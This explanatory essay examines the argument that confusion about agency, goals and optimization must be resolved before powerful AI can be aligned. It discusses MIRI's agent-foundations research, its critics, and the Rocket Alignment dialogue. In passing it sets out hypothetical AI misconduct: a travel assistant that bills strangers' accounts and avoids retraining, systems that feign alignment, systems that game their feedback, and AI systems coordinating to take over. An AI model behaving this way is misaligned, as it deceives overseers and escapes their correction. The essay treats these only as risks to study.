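# The Argument That Confusion About Agency Must Be Resolved Before AI Can Be Reliably Aligned

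## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers argue that no one can reliably make a powerful AI system do what its developers intend while people are still confused about basic concepts such as "goal", "agent" and "optimization". They conclude that people need to clear up this confusion before building such a system.

Most people who make this argument have worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and whose president is Nate Soares. Their field, agent foundations, uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals, reasoning and self-reference are, to help make AI safe.

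Yudkowsky's best-known version of the claim is a 2018 dialogue about people who want to hit the Moon with a rocket before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. In a 2018 research update for MIRI, Soares wrote that today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" probably cannot support the precision needed to steer a very powerful system. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, in MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), suspected that the field was "working with the wrong basic concepts" and thought this was a bad position for developers of powerful systems. John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, wants mathematical formulations of concepts that keep working under heavy optimization. He calls these formulations True Names.

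Demski's later *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes an exercise in which one person proposes a plan for safe AI and another looks for ways to break it. The same words keep coming up ("optimization", "agent", "values", "beliefs"), and confusion about them seems to block progress. In his current project description at MATS, a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, he writes that there are still fundamental unknowns about how to construct a safety argument, especially one that shows when an agent can trust another.

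Yudkowsky and Soares have since changed their advice. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare alignment research to alchemy and argue that it cannot mature through trial and error the way submarine engineering did. Soares still sees confusion about agency as a problem, but in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he no longer thinks the alignment work can feasibly be finished before powerful systems arrive, barring an uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumph. He would rather the world stopped building towards such systems.

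### How trained networks are made

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose a firm trains an assistant to keep its customers' travel costs down. The assistant is aligned if it keeps looking for cheap fares when it first finds a stranger's unprotected account that it could bill instead. Deciding what purpose the assistant should serve is a separate task. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, makes the same distinction for a Moon mission, where choosing a landing site is separate from getting the craft there.

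With an ordinary program, a developer could look for the rule about other people's accounts and correct it. Current AI systems contain no such line of code. They are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next.

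Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds in a passage, looks at the probability that the network gave to the word that in fact came next, and computes a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network gave the right word a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.30; at 20 percent it falls to 1.61. Calculus then yields, for each parameter, the direction in which a slight change would lower the loss, and the program moves all of them a small step that way:

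$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. This method is called gradient descent. The program repeats the step many times with more passages, and in a large model each repetition adjusts billions of numbers.

Even the loss is a stand-in for what the engineers want. They do not train directly on accuracy because, as a textbook from the publisher Manning explains, accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right. In the example above, raising the correct word's probability from 10 to 20 percent would leave accuracy unchanged as long as some other word still stood at 30 percent, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. After this first phase, developers usually go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the same kind of small adjustments using a score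 based on people's judgements of the model's answers.

Nobody writes down the system's goals. Developers do write documents about how they want a model to behave, and they train on them, but this affects the model only through more adjustments to the same numbers. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish knowledge of the training process from knowledge of the numbers it produces, which public debate tends to run together. Engineers can read the code that adjusts the numbers, and they know a good deal about which settings produce capable models, but hardly anyone looks at the resulting numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In the same speech, Clark describes himself as a technology optimist who sees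 no technical blockers ahead. So a person can accept this account of how AI systems come about without sharing MIRI's pessimism about what follows from it.

### Agents, goals and the gap between training and pursuit

In the everyday sense, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on how it represents the world and what it is trying to achieve. A delivery driver who takes another road after hearing that a bridge is closed is an agent, while a parcel sliding down a chute is not, even though it also ends up in the right place. People disagree about whether this distinction can be made exact.

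Optimization is a process that pushes the world towards a small set of otherwise unlikely states. Soares's example is a sheet of paper with a cancer cure printed on it. Almost none of the ways ink might fall on a page would spell out a cure, so if such a page exists, something must have steered events towards it. Companies want AI systems that can do this over long periods. Soares argues that a system that keeps hitting such narrow targets in a large and surprising world will care about outcomes in a behavioural sense, but he makes no claim about whether anything inside it resembles human caring.

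An agent's goal is what its choices are directed at, which can differ from what it was trained or rewarded for. The standard example is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection strongly favoured genes that spread, but the brains it produced do not aim at spreading genes. People like ice cream frozen but dislike it melted, which is an oddly specific result of selection for reproductive success. They also use birth control, which directly works against reproduction. Soares expects AI systems to turn out the same way, with goals that are "weird and specific" correlates of the training signal.

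A training score can distinguish two internal procedures only if they behave differently somewhere in the training data. For example, if an agent is rewarded each time it reaches a diamond and nothing else in the training rooms shines, the reward fits the goal of reaching shiny things as well as it fits the goal of reaching diamonds. Demski adds a possibility that no choice of rooms removes. Whatever the developers are trying to teach with feedback, the feedback also fits a system that models the feedback process in detail and aims for good marks. He argues that the training signal alone cannot rule out such a system, though he does not predict that training will produce one.

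The diamond example comes from a commenter on Demski's post, who drew the opposite lesson from it. A network that already has a concept of diamonds, and no detailed model of its own training, may well associate its early rewards with diamonds, and those early habits could then keep the worse alternative from forming. The commenter wanted researchers to run the experiment before they rejected simple reinforcement learning. Evolution cannot settle this because it is a single case, which proves that strong selection can produce off-target goals but does not show how often it does. A developer can also do things that natural selection could not, such as inspect the result halfway through and change the training data.

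Another gap arises earlier in the process, between what developers intend and what the score rewards. Wentworth points out that if human raters sometimes mark bad answers as good, training favours whatever looks good to them. An assistant could then pursue exactly what the score rewarded and still not do what its developers intended.

### Deconfusion

Soares uses the word "deconfusion" for the work he thinks is missing. He defines it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides would give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he no longer had the problem, although he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he had learned the concepts that Georg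 Cantor and others developed in the nineteenth century.

Those concepts resolve the puzzle in a few lines. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight new items to the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't change its size, because the new items can be paired with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number with the number eight higher. Eight plus infinity is therefore infinity. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, since removing every number from 9 upwards leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. The step that led to 8 = 0 is therefore invalid. A student can learn this in an afternoon, and a large part of why Soares likes it is that everyone can benefit once one person has done the work.

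Soares thinks that "optimization" and "aiming" are still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. He writes that if pressed to explain them, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense, and he takes that as a sign that he is confused. For example, nobody needs to fear that the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo will take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, and the obvious reason is that they reason about a board and not about reality. But reasoning about reality cannot require knowing the laws of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers managed without them. Soares cannot explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled beliefs about a forest full of spirits count as a picture of the world when a perfect representation of a chessboard does not, and he suspects that the question itself is badly put. Yet some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when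 a system starts to reason about reality.

One researcher's admission of confusion is modest evidence about a whole field, and another of Soares's examples from the history of science can support either side. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena using intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines of mathematics. Soares emphasizes that Maxwell's equations let the field build quickly, but Faraday got a long way without them. The claim about AI holds only if intuitions like Faraday's are not enough to aim a powerful system. Soares thinks they are not, because the precision required grows with the force that one has to direct.

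### Embedded agency

The most developed attempt to say where the confusion lies is a survey by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), *Embedded Agency*, first published online in 2018. It opens with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never needs to think about himself. The second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full description of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can think about and alter herself, and her parts can go wrong. Embedded agency is Emmy's situation, which every physical AI system shares.

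The existing mathematics describes Alexei. Its purest form is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is of a different and more powerful kind than any of the environments it considers. AIXI also assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, whereas someone with physical access to a real robot can change the robot's policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines this assumption.

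Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four areas. Decision theory is about how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world. Embedded world-models is about how an agent can reason with a useful model of the larger world that contains it. Robust delegation is about how an agent can build a more intelligent successor (a later system, or a changed version of itself) that still serves the original agent's goals. Subsystem alignment is about how an agent can keep its parts, including any that start to optimize for something else, from working against the whole.

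Demski and Garrabrant stress that the areas overlap. Most of the problems in them are older than the labels. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* had already grouped several of the institute's earlier topics under robust delegation, including how to teach a system human values and how to reason about agents smarter than oneself.

A common way to evaluate an action A is to calculate the probability of a good outcome B given A, which is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. Alexei can do this for any button. But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do A, then A has probability zero, so A and B together also have probability zero, and the calculation becomes 0/0. Her self-knowledge prevents her from assessing the alternative this way, even though people can say what would have happened if they had acted differently.

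Researchers have developed some mathematics for embedded agents, though it is less settled than the mathematics for agents that stand outside their environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent is part of the universe it models, so it predicts its own actions too, and it chooses by conditioning on what it might do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* examines the most direct way of turning AIXI into an embedded agent, which is to let one universal distribution cover both actions and observations. Useful guarantees about the actions proved hard to obtain, so the paper treats the action sequence as if an adversary had picked it.

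In their afterword, *Embedded Curiosities*, Garrabrant and Demski treat the puzzles in the four areas as a symptom of inadequate concepts of agency, not as a list of ways in which AI systems will fail. In most cases they do not link a particular puzzle to a particular accident, and they do not imagine a future system failing because it was "too Bayesian". They argue that if the best available concepts of agency stop working as soon as the agent is part of its world, then people who use those concepts to think about AI are probably thinking badly. They doubt that the ordinary work of making systems more capable will fix this, since evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. The afterword sets aside the further question of whether developers need better concepts to align what they build, because the arguments about it "are pretty long".

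## The argument in five premises, and its weaker and stronger versions

People who defend the claim rarely lay it out as a series of steps, and they do not all defend the same thing. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found the debate scattered over forums and private conversations, and it was often unclear what the disagreements were. "Highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD, is MIRI's name for its research programme in agent foundations. The argument comes down to five premises:

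1. Powerful AI systems will optimize hard, so small errors in what they aim at will have large effects, and there may be no second try.
2. To aim such a system, or to check what it aims at, people need concepts that keep working under that pressure.
3. Present concepts of goal, optimization and agency do not.
4. Experiments that rely on those concepts will not repair them.
5. Direct conceptual work can repair them in time.

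If the assistant that a firm trained to keep its customers' travel costs down is weak and its goal is slightly wrong, it books flights at four in the morning, customers complain, and the firm retrains it. A far more capable assistant with the same flaw might notice that it could cut costs by charging trips to strangers, and that complaints lead to retraining. The usual explanation for why the flaw grows is Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops tracking what it stands for once someone makes it a target.

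Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but without it premise 3 would describe the normal condition of a young science, in which researchers work with half-understood ideas and improve them as results come in.

### The first critical try

In a written conversation in 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, argued about how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky expected people to fail because they would have to get some dangerous steps right on the first attempt, in conditions "where one mistake kills you". While a system is weak, its developers can watch it go wrong, switch it off and train it again. At some point they run a system that could overpower humanity, and everyone's safety then depends on what it does. If the developers got its goal wrong, they won't survive to correct it. Their methods may have passed every earlier test, but those tests all took place when people could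 survive a failure.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the critical try as the point when AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Someone drinking from a bottle of water gets one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, and nobody worries, because it almost certainly doesn't. People also got the Moon landing right the first time, complicated as it was, because they had practised in safer settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith takes the core worry to be that safer settings cannot teach us enough about AI, for instance because the systems would work against attempts to discover their motives.

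He also thinks the usual version, in which one AI system can take over by itself, is avoidable. Defensive technology and other powerful systems might keep any single system in check, and he wants people to work towards that. But if the defence consists of other AI systems, those systems might coordinate to take over, which he expects to be harder to prevent. Even without coordination, many systems might seize power separately in a short period, for example during a war, and leave people no time to recover.

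Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from these by ordinary trial and error. He also doubts that there will be one large jump from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase.

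Deception is a hard case for this reply, because an AI system that pretended to be aligned would make the results of other experiments misleading. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they solve it, they can then study the problems it was hiding, and if they fail, those other problems hardly matter.

But he concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He says this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. He therefore mostly disputes premise 4, because he accepts that there may be no second try but denies that this makes earlier experiments uninformative.

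Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a way to get a second try with early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers would build and test safeguards that let them correct course if their model turned out to be misaligned, much as bumpers on a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter. This works only while people can still overrule the model, and Yudkowsky expects that they won't be able to.

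Ngo raises a different difficulty, that premise 1 may depend on the kind of concept that premise 3 rejects. Yudkowsky predicts danger from what he calls consequentialism, roughly reasoning that forecasts outcomes, looks for obstacles and finds ways around them. In remarks that open the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo asks whether this abstraction is well defined enough to base predictions on at all. He compares it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, and says he would like to see successful advance predictions because they help distinguish a crisp concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong test. He says nobody asked Newton to show that calculus was powerful by pointing to a valuable object it had produced, and that the sensible question was whether the planets fitted the mathematics. Ngo replies that the use of calculus in mechanics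 is so clearly defined that it leaves little room for this kind of confusion.

The objection does not defeat the argument, since people can have good reason to distrust a bridge without knowing how to build a sound one. A rough concept of optimization might justify a warning even if it can't support a guarantee. But the roughness of the concept should limit confidence in the warning. Christiano similarly complains that Yudkowsky's reasoning about consequentialism is too sloppy for the conclusions he draws from it.

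### Necessity and priority

Premises 1 to 4 support the necessity claim that nobody will reliably align a powerful AI system until people repair their basic concepts, and that experiments alone won't repair them. The priority claim is that alignment researchers should therefore put direct conceptual work first. The priority claim also needs premise 5, because there is little point in prioritizing work that nobody can finish in time.

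The two claims can differ widely in probability. Someone who thinks each of the first four premises is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think the necessity claim is about 41 percent likely. If they also think premise 5 is 50 percent likely given the first four, the probability that all five premises hold is about 20 percent. A 41 percent chance that alignment will fail without better concepts is alarming, so this person might want to slow AI development down while expecting little from the research. Soares's current call for the world to stop building towards powerful systems rests on a more confident version of the same view.

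Someone could accept that the conceptual work is necessary and still expect machines to do most of it. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that help to solve alignment before they build any that would decide to take over the world. He did not concede the necessity claim, but someone who did could use his suggestion to reject the priority claim. They would spend the next few years making research assistants safe enough to use, and leave the theory of agency to them. Yudkowsky objects that to solve alignment for people, an AI system would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considers more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. In the later discussion he says that asking for systems weak enough to be safe but able to do work strong enough to save the world is like asking for "nonwet water". Ngo answers that the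 level of ability matters, since humans are general intelligences too and no individual human can destroy the world.

The research could also do harm. Wei Dai has argued that better theories of reasoning could speed up AI capabilities and leave less time for alignment. Rice and Manheim report that he gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. If he is right, someone could think the theory necessary and still want to hold it back until AI development has slowed.

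### Rice and Manheim's four versions

Rice and Manheim build on a 2020 forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, which Rice published under the name riceissa. They call their four versions incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

The weakest version, incidental utility, holds that agent foundations research does some good for AI safety. Its defenders do not need to show that the research does more good than other work or that alignment would fail without it, so someone can accept it and reject both the priority claim and the necessity claim. Dai has defended decision theory in this way, arguing that it helps us understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. This version is easy to defend because it leaves open how to divide people and money between research programmes.

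In the deconfusion version, becoming less confused about agency is both helpful and necessary, but an exact theory is not required. Rice and Manheim find this version in the writings of Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI. Demski says he doesn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world", yet he finds AI safety work "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". Soares expects general benefits. Understanding counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would have happened otherwise) would help people understand the first AGI systems, which would give them a better chance against deception, unstable goals and unforeseen problems.

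Precise specification requires more, namely a theory of rational agency exact enough for people to build an advanced AI system from the ground up. Demski has said he expects this to become possible at some point, but he has not said he is working towards it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that success in AI would take enough mastery of rationality "to build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". But he was writing about AI research in general, so the remark is weaker evidence of what he wants from alignment research.

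The prediction version is the most demanding. Its goal is a theory for predicting roughly how any agent will act, including a neural network that no one understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for this, although some critics seem to have thought that MIRI was aiming at it. Wentworth does argue for it, and told Rice that he considers it "both sufficient and true" as a case for making the research the top priority, though he does not think the case for priority depends on it.

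Rice and Manheim use logic to separate the last two versions. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act. "Satisfying" means roughly that the operators have a good idea of how the system reasons inside, and that a person trained to look for security flaws could be confident in it. Precise specification requires a theory that makes this true of at least one system, and prediction requires a theory that makes it true of all of them:

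$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

The symbol ∃ stands for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all". A "there exists" theory shows developers how to build one safe system, which helps only if they use that method instead of a cheaper one. With a "for all" theory, an auditor could examine any system a company had already trained. Premise 2 covers both aiming a system and checking one, so someone who accepts it still has to say which kind of theory they want.

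Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, replied to Rice that prediction seemed too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, a computer science result named after a different Rice, which implies that no general procedure can settle every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. The theory would therefore need some limits on how people design the agent. Bensinger thought that people were unlikely to get a predictive theory during the critical period when AGI is new. Wentworth describes a more modest goal than the name suggests. He wants a theory that is predictive in the way statistical mechanics is. Physicists can't in practice calculate the behaviour of a gas from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but statistical mechanics still lets them predict things like pressure. Rice's theorem does not rule out useful approximate predictions about the systems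 that people actually build.

Rice and Manheim then combine the three stronger versions into a Boolean expression, a formula whose parts are each either true or false:

$$S \wedge N \wedge \bigl(I \vee (T \wedge U) \vee F\bigr)$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The letters stand for these statements:

- S: AI safety matters.
- N: Safety research on machine-learning systems is not promising.
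- I: Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- T: People can find a precise theory.
- U: People can use a precise theory to help align AGI.
- F: People can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

The expression shows how people can agree on a good deal and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose someone grants S and N, thinks an imprecise theory is useless (I is false), and expects people to find a precise theory (T is true) that turns out not to help (U is false). For this person, the case for HRAD depends entirely on F. Christiano seems to deny T, since he expects good reasoning to be messy in its details. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted U, because a precise theory might be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

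N matters more than its place in the formula suggests. If N is false and ordinary work on trained models is promising, the whole expression is false, however good the theory might be. The expression also leaves out time. A precise theory that arrives twenty years after the first dangerous system would make T true but would not support premise 5.

### Shah's objection about levels of inference

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that an imprecise theory can reliably support conclusions one step away, but not two. He places agent foundations two steps from AGI, with machine learning in between.

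Evolutionary theory, for example, explains in one step why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and a rough idea of natural selection is enough for that. Programmers, by contrast, build search engines on programming languages, which are built on machine code, which depends on logic gates. They can build so many layers because each one behaves almost exactly as specified. If adding two numbers gave only roughly the right answer, nobody could build much on it.

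The objection mainly threatens the deconfusion version, whose defenders say they can do without a precise theory. Shah does value some deconfusion. In his reply to Rice's post, he says it is important that people have cleared up the old idea that they could always just unplug an AGI, because that idea is directly about AGI safety and so is only one step away. His impression is that HRAD work is further off.

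One reply is to change what counts as precise. Two years before the joint paper, Manheim disagreed with Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that works across two or more levels. He argued that every added level loses accuracy, even in physics. Physicists can move between levels because they know how much accuracy they are losing, whereas economists don't know how errors in their psychological assumptions will affect their picture of a whole market. On this view, agent foundations could support long chains of inference if its theories came with estimates of their own error. That would meet Shah's objection, but such estimates would be hard to produce for concepts that even their defenders call confused.

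Demski replies that confidence doesn't always come from an accurate model. In computer security, experts trust a system when the argument for its safety rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and they usually don't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answers that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If the theory is one or more steps removed from that system, it's hard even to state the assumptions, let alone be confident in them.

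Kosoy tries to shorten the chain. Ideally, she wants a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm satisfies the definition. If that isn't available in time, she would settle for enough theory to model every way the system could fail, along with informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids those failures. Shah is more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD because they concern the system that people will eventually build. Kosoy thinks her plans and HRAD are connected. For instance, human values are probably embedded in the world to some extent, so a definition of alignment may need the theory of embedded agency. Her reply doesn't refute Shah's principle, but it gives agent foundations researchers a reason to say which part of an eventual safety argument their results would supply.

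### Ngo's objection that empirical work also deconfuses

Ngo also wants deconfusion, though he does not insist on a precise theory, and he doubts that precise mathematical research is the way to achieve it. In his comment on Rice's post, he says he would like HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Rice and Manheim cite him for the broader point that research on machine-learning systems also makes people less confused about minds and agency. This challenges premise 4, because HRAD may then not be the best route even for someone who puts deconfusion first.

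He compares the study of intelligence to the study of electricity. People worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current in a wire is a flow of electrons. They eventually needed the deeper account to explain cases that circuit laws did not, but they reached it after studying how electricity behaves for a long time.

Rice's statement of the case for HRAD includes the reply that other approaches may bring some clarity but don't break thinking down into small enough parts. In iterated amplification, for example, people use AI assistants to help train more capable ones. Researchers could learn a great deal about how such a scheme behaves and still not know what it is for one of the assistants to have a goal. Demski has also disputed the idea that his field studies only perfect reasoners. He says that its researchers inherited an idealized picture of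 rationality and that much of their work tries to adapt that picture to agents with limited computing power.

Neither reply shows that experiments can't resolve the confusion. In the history Soares uses to explain deconfusion, no measurement would have resolved the puzzle about eight plus infinity, but Maxwell's equations drew on years of experiments by people who lacked the right concepts. Premise 4 is much weaker if confusion about goals resembles electromagnetism before Maxwell than if it resembles the puzzle about infinity. Ngo has acknowledged that his criticisms a couple of times missed what mattered to the researchers, partly because they had never set out their position clearly enough to criticize. Bensinger's explanation is that it's hard to say in advance what becoming less confused will look like.

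## The comparison with aiming a rocket at the Moon

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, is set in a world that has aircraft but not calculus or Newton's laws, and where most people think the Sun goes round the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as Yudkowsky's own institute. Alfonso has heard that people at her institute worry about "spaceplanes" possessed by evil spirits, and he is sceptical.

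Beth says the newspapers write about spirits, but her own worry is that a rocket pointed at the Moon and launched won't get there, and that nobody can say where to point it instead. Alfonso draws on his knowledge of aircraft and suggests that the pilot could aim at the Moon and adjust on the way, and that astronomers could use telescopes to find a good place to land. He then looks at the institute's research and finds that it is about cannonballs.

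Beth and her colleagues want to know how to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it keeps circling and never lands. They call this the "tiling positions" problem, because the ball would repeatedly return to its starting point. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach space with a cannon. Beth knows that, but she uses cannons because people have had good mathematics for them since the sixteenth century. By contrast, she can't even prove that a rocket with varying thrust and air friction won't fly around the Earth in a perfect square.

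The institute also pays people to add up large numbers of tiny vectors (arrows that stand for small movements). Alfonso can't imagine a future pilot getting into trouble because his vectors aren't tiny enough. Beth replies that he keeps trying to connect the mathematics too directly to the design of a spaceplane. Her colleagues are still confused about why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, and they don't expect to be able to plan a Moon landing until they understand things like that.

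### What the rocket problems stand for

Soares had used the same comparison three years earlier, in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), where he spelled out several of the parallels that the dialogue leaves readers to work out.

| In the rocket story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits in spaceplanes | News stories about AI that turns evil |
| Fins that keep a craft stable in wind | Safety engineering on present systems |
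| A detailed map of the Moon | Deciding what a powerful AI system should do |
| A path that ends in a soft landing | A method for making the system act as intended |
| Ideal cannonballs | Simplified mathematical agents |
| "Tiling positions" | Tiling agents, which build successors that keep their goals |
| "Logical undiscreteness" | Reasoning under logical uncertainty |

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. For example, the definition of pi determines its trillion-trillionth digit, but someone who hasn't calculated that digit might reasonably think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a rational agent to give every logical consequence of its beliefs a probability of 1, so the chance must be 0 or 1. Soares is concerned that the existing theory of rational agents describes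 only agents that already know all of logic, which nobody could build. He doesn't expect an AI system to cause a disaster by mishandling a digit of pi.

The parallel between orbits and tiling agents is looser. An orbiting ball returns to the same position at the same speed, and a tiling agent passes its goals to each successor it builds. But a rocket can reach the Moon without circling the Earth, whereas an AI system that rewrites itself has to keep its goals through every rewrite to stay safe.

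### The cannonball and the Moon in numbers

The dialogue contains no physics, because Beth doesn't have any yet. With calculus and Newton's laws, her two problems take a few lines.

A falling ball speeds up by 9.81 metres per second every second. To estimate how far it falls in the first second, one can pretend that its speed changes only in small jumps and add up the distances it falls between them. This is the work with tiny vectors that Alfonso found so odd. Ten jumps give 4.41 metres, a hundred give 4.86, and a thousand give 4.90. The sums approach 4.905 metres, which calculus gives directly as $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$.

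A ball that someone fires horizontally falls just as far, but meanwhile the round Earth curves away beneath it. Over a distance $d$, the surface drops below a straight horizontal line by about $d^2/2R$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. The ball stays at the same height if the two drops are equal:

$$\frac{gt^2}{2} = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx 7.9 \text{ km/s}$$

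At this speed the ball travels 7.9 km in the first second and falls 4.9 metres, and the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount. The ball would circle an airless Earth in about 84 minutes.

The Moon is about 384,000 km away and travels at about 1 km/s. During a three-day flight it moves some 265,000 km, 76 times its own width, so a spacecraft aimed at the Moon's position at launch would miss by a long way.

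Alfonso's next idea is to aim ahead of the Moon. A craft leaves low orbit for the Moon at about 11 km/s. If it kept that speed in a straight line, it would arrive in under ten hours, and the Moon would have moved only 36,000 km, so he would aim 36,000 km ahead. But the Earth's gravity slows the craft to less than 1 km/s by the time it has travelled as far as the Moon, which is why the trip takes three days. Gravity also bends the path so much that the craft sets out from almost the opposite side of the Earth from where it will meet the Moon. When it fires its engine, its nose points roughly 40 degrees behind the Moon, so Alfonso would correct his aim in the wrong direction.

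### Why failing at the simple problem matters

Beth thinks that anyone who could plan a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. Nobody at her institute can solve it, which alarms her. Her reasoning is sound for rockets, because a rocket with its engine off follows the same law as a cannonball. Someone who can't work out the ball's path can't work out the rocket's either.

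It is much less clear that trained neural networks are related to MIRI's simplified agents in the same way. People often do hard things without a theory of easier ones. A cyclist can ride through heavy traffic without being able to explain why a bicycle stays up. But cyclists learn by falling off, and a defender of Beth's position would say that developers of a very powerful AI system can't safely learn that way.

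Alfonso also accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. She answers that no theorem will make her feel safe, and that she wants mathematics so that people can find out when they are wrong. If a proposal is precise, one person can predict what a design would do in a certain situation, another can show that the prediction is wrong, and the first can change the design. The inventor of a vague proposal can always answer an objection by saying that his rocket won't do that.

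She then roughly estimates that an idea that sounds plausible, and that nobody has managed to refute, has about a 0 percent chance of landing a rocket on the Moon. An idea that seems extremely solid might have an 85 percent chance under the best conditions. Her institute is trying to move the chance of success away from zero, not raise it from 99 to 100 percent.

The Moon's size in the sky makes the near-zero figure reasonable for rockets. A straight shot in a random direction would hit the Moon about once in 200,000 attempts. For AI, the figure depends on how many of the goals that training might produce would be acceptable, and we can't learn that from the comparison with rockets. In a forum discussion of the dialogue, one of Yudkowsky's defenders said it was meant to explain Yudkowsky's view of the state of alignment research, not to argue that the view was correct. He thought it was still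 useful, because people who hadn't considered that they might be missing something as basic as calculus could now look for evidence about it.

### Steering on the way

Alfonso is right that people steer rockets. The path to the Moon that uses the least fuel takes about five days, and an error of one metre per second in the starting speed shifts the far end of that path by about 4,200 km, more than the Moon's width. Nobody should expect to launch that accurately, so any sensible plan includes corrections on the way.

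Beth never proposed to do without steering fins or a pilot. She worries that the fins may stop working high up, and that a pilot will be able to correct a good course but not turn round after badly missing. She is right on both counts, because fins push against air, and in space a craft can change course only by throwing out propellant it has brought along. The pilot also has to know which course to return to, and can't work that out by keeping the Moon in the window.

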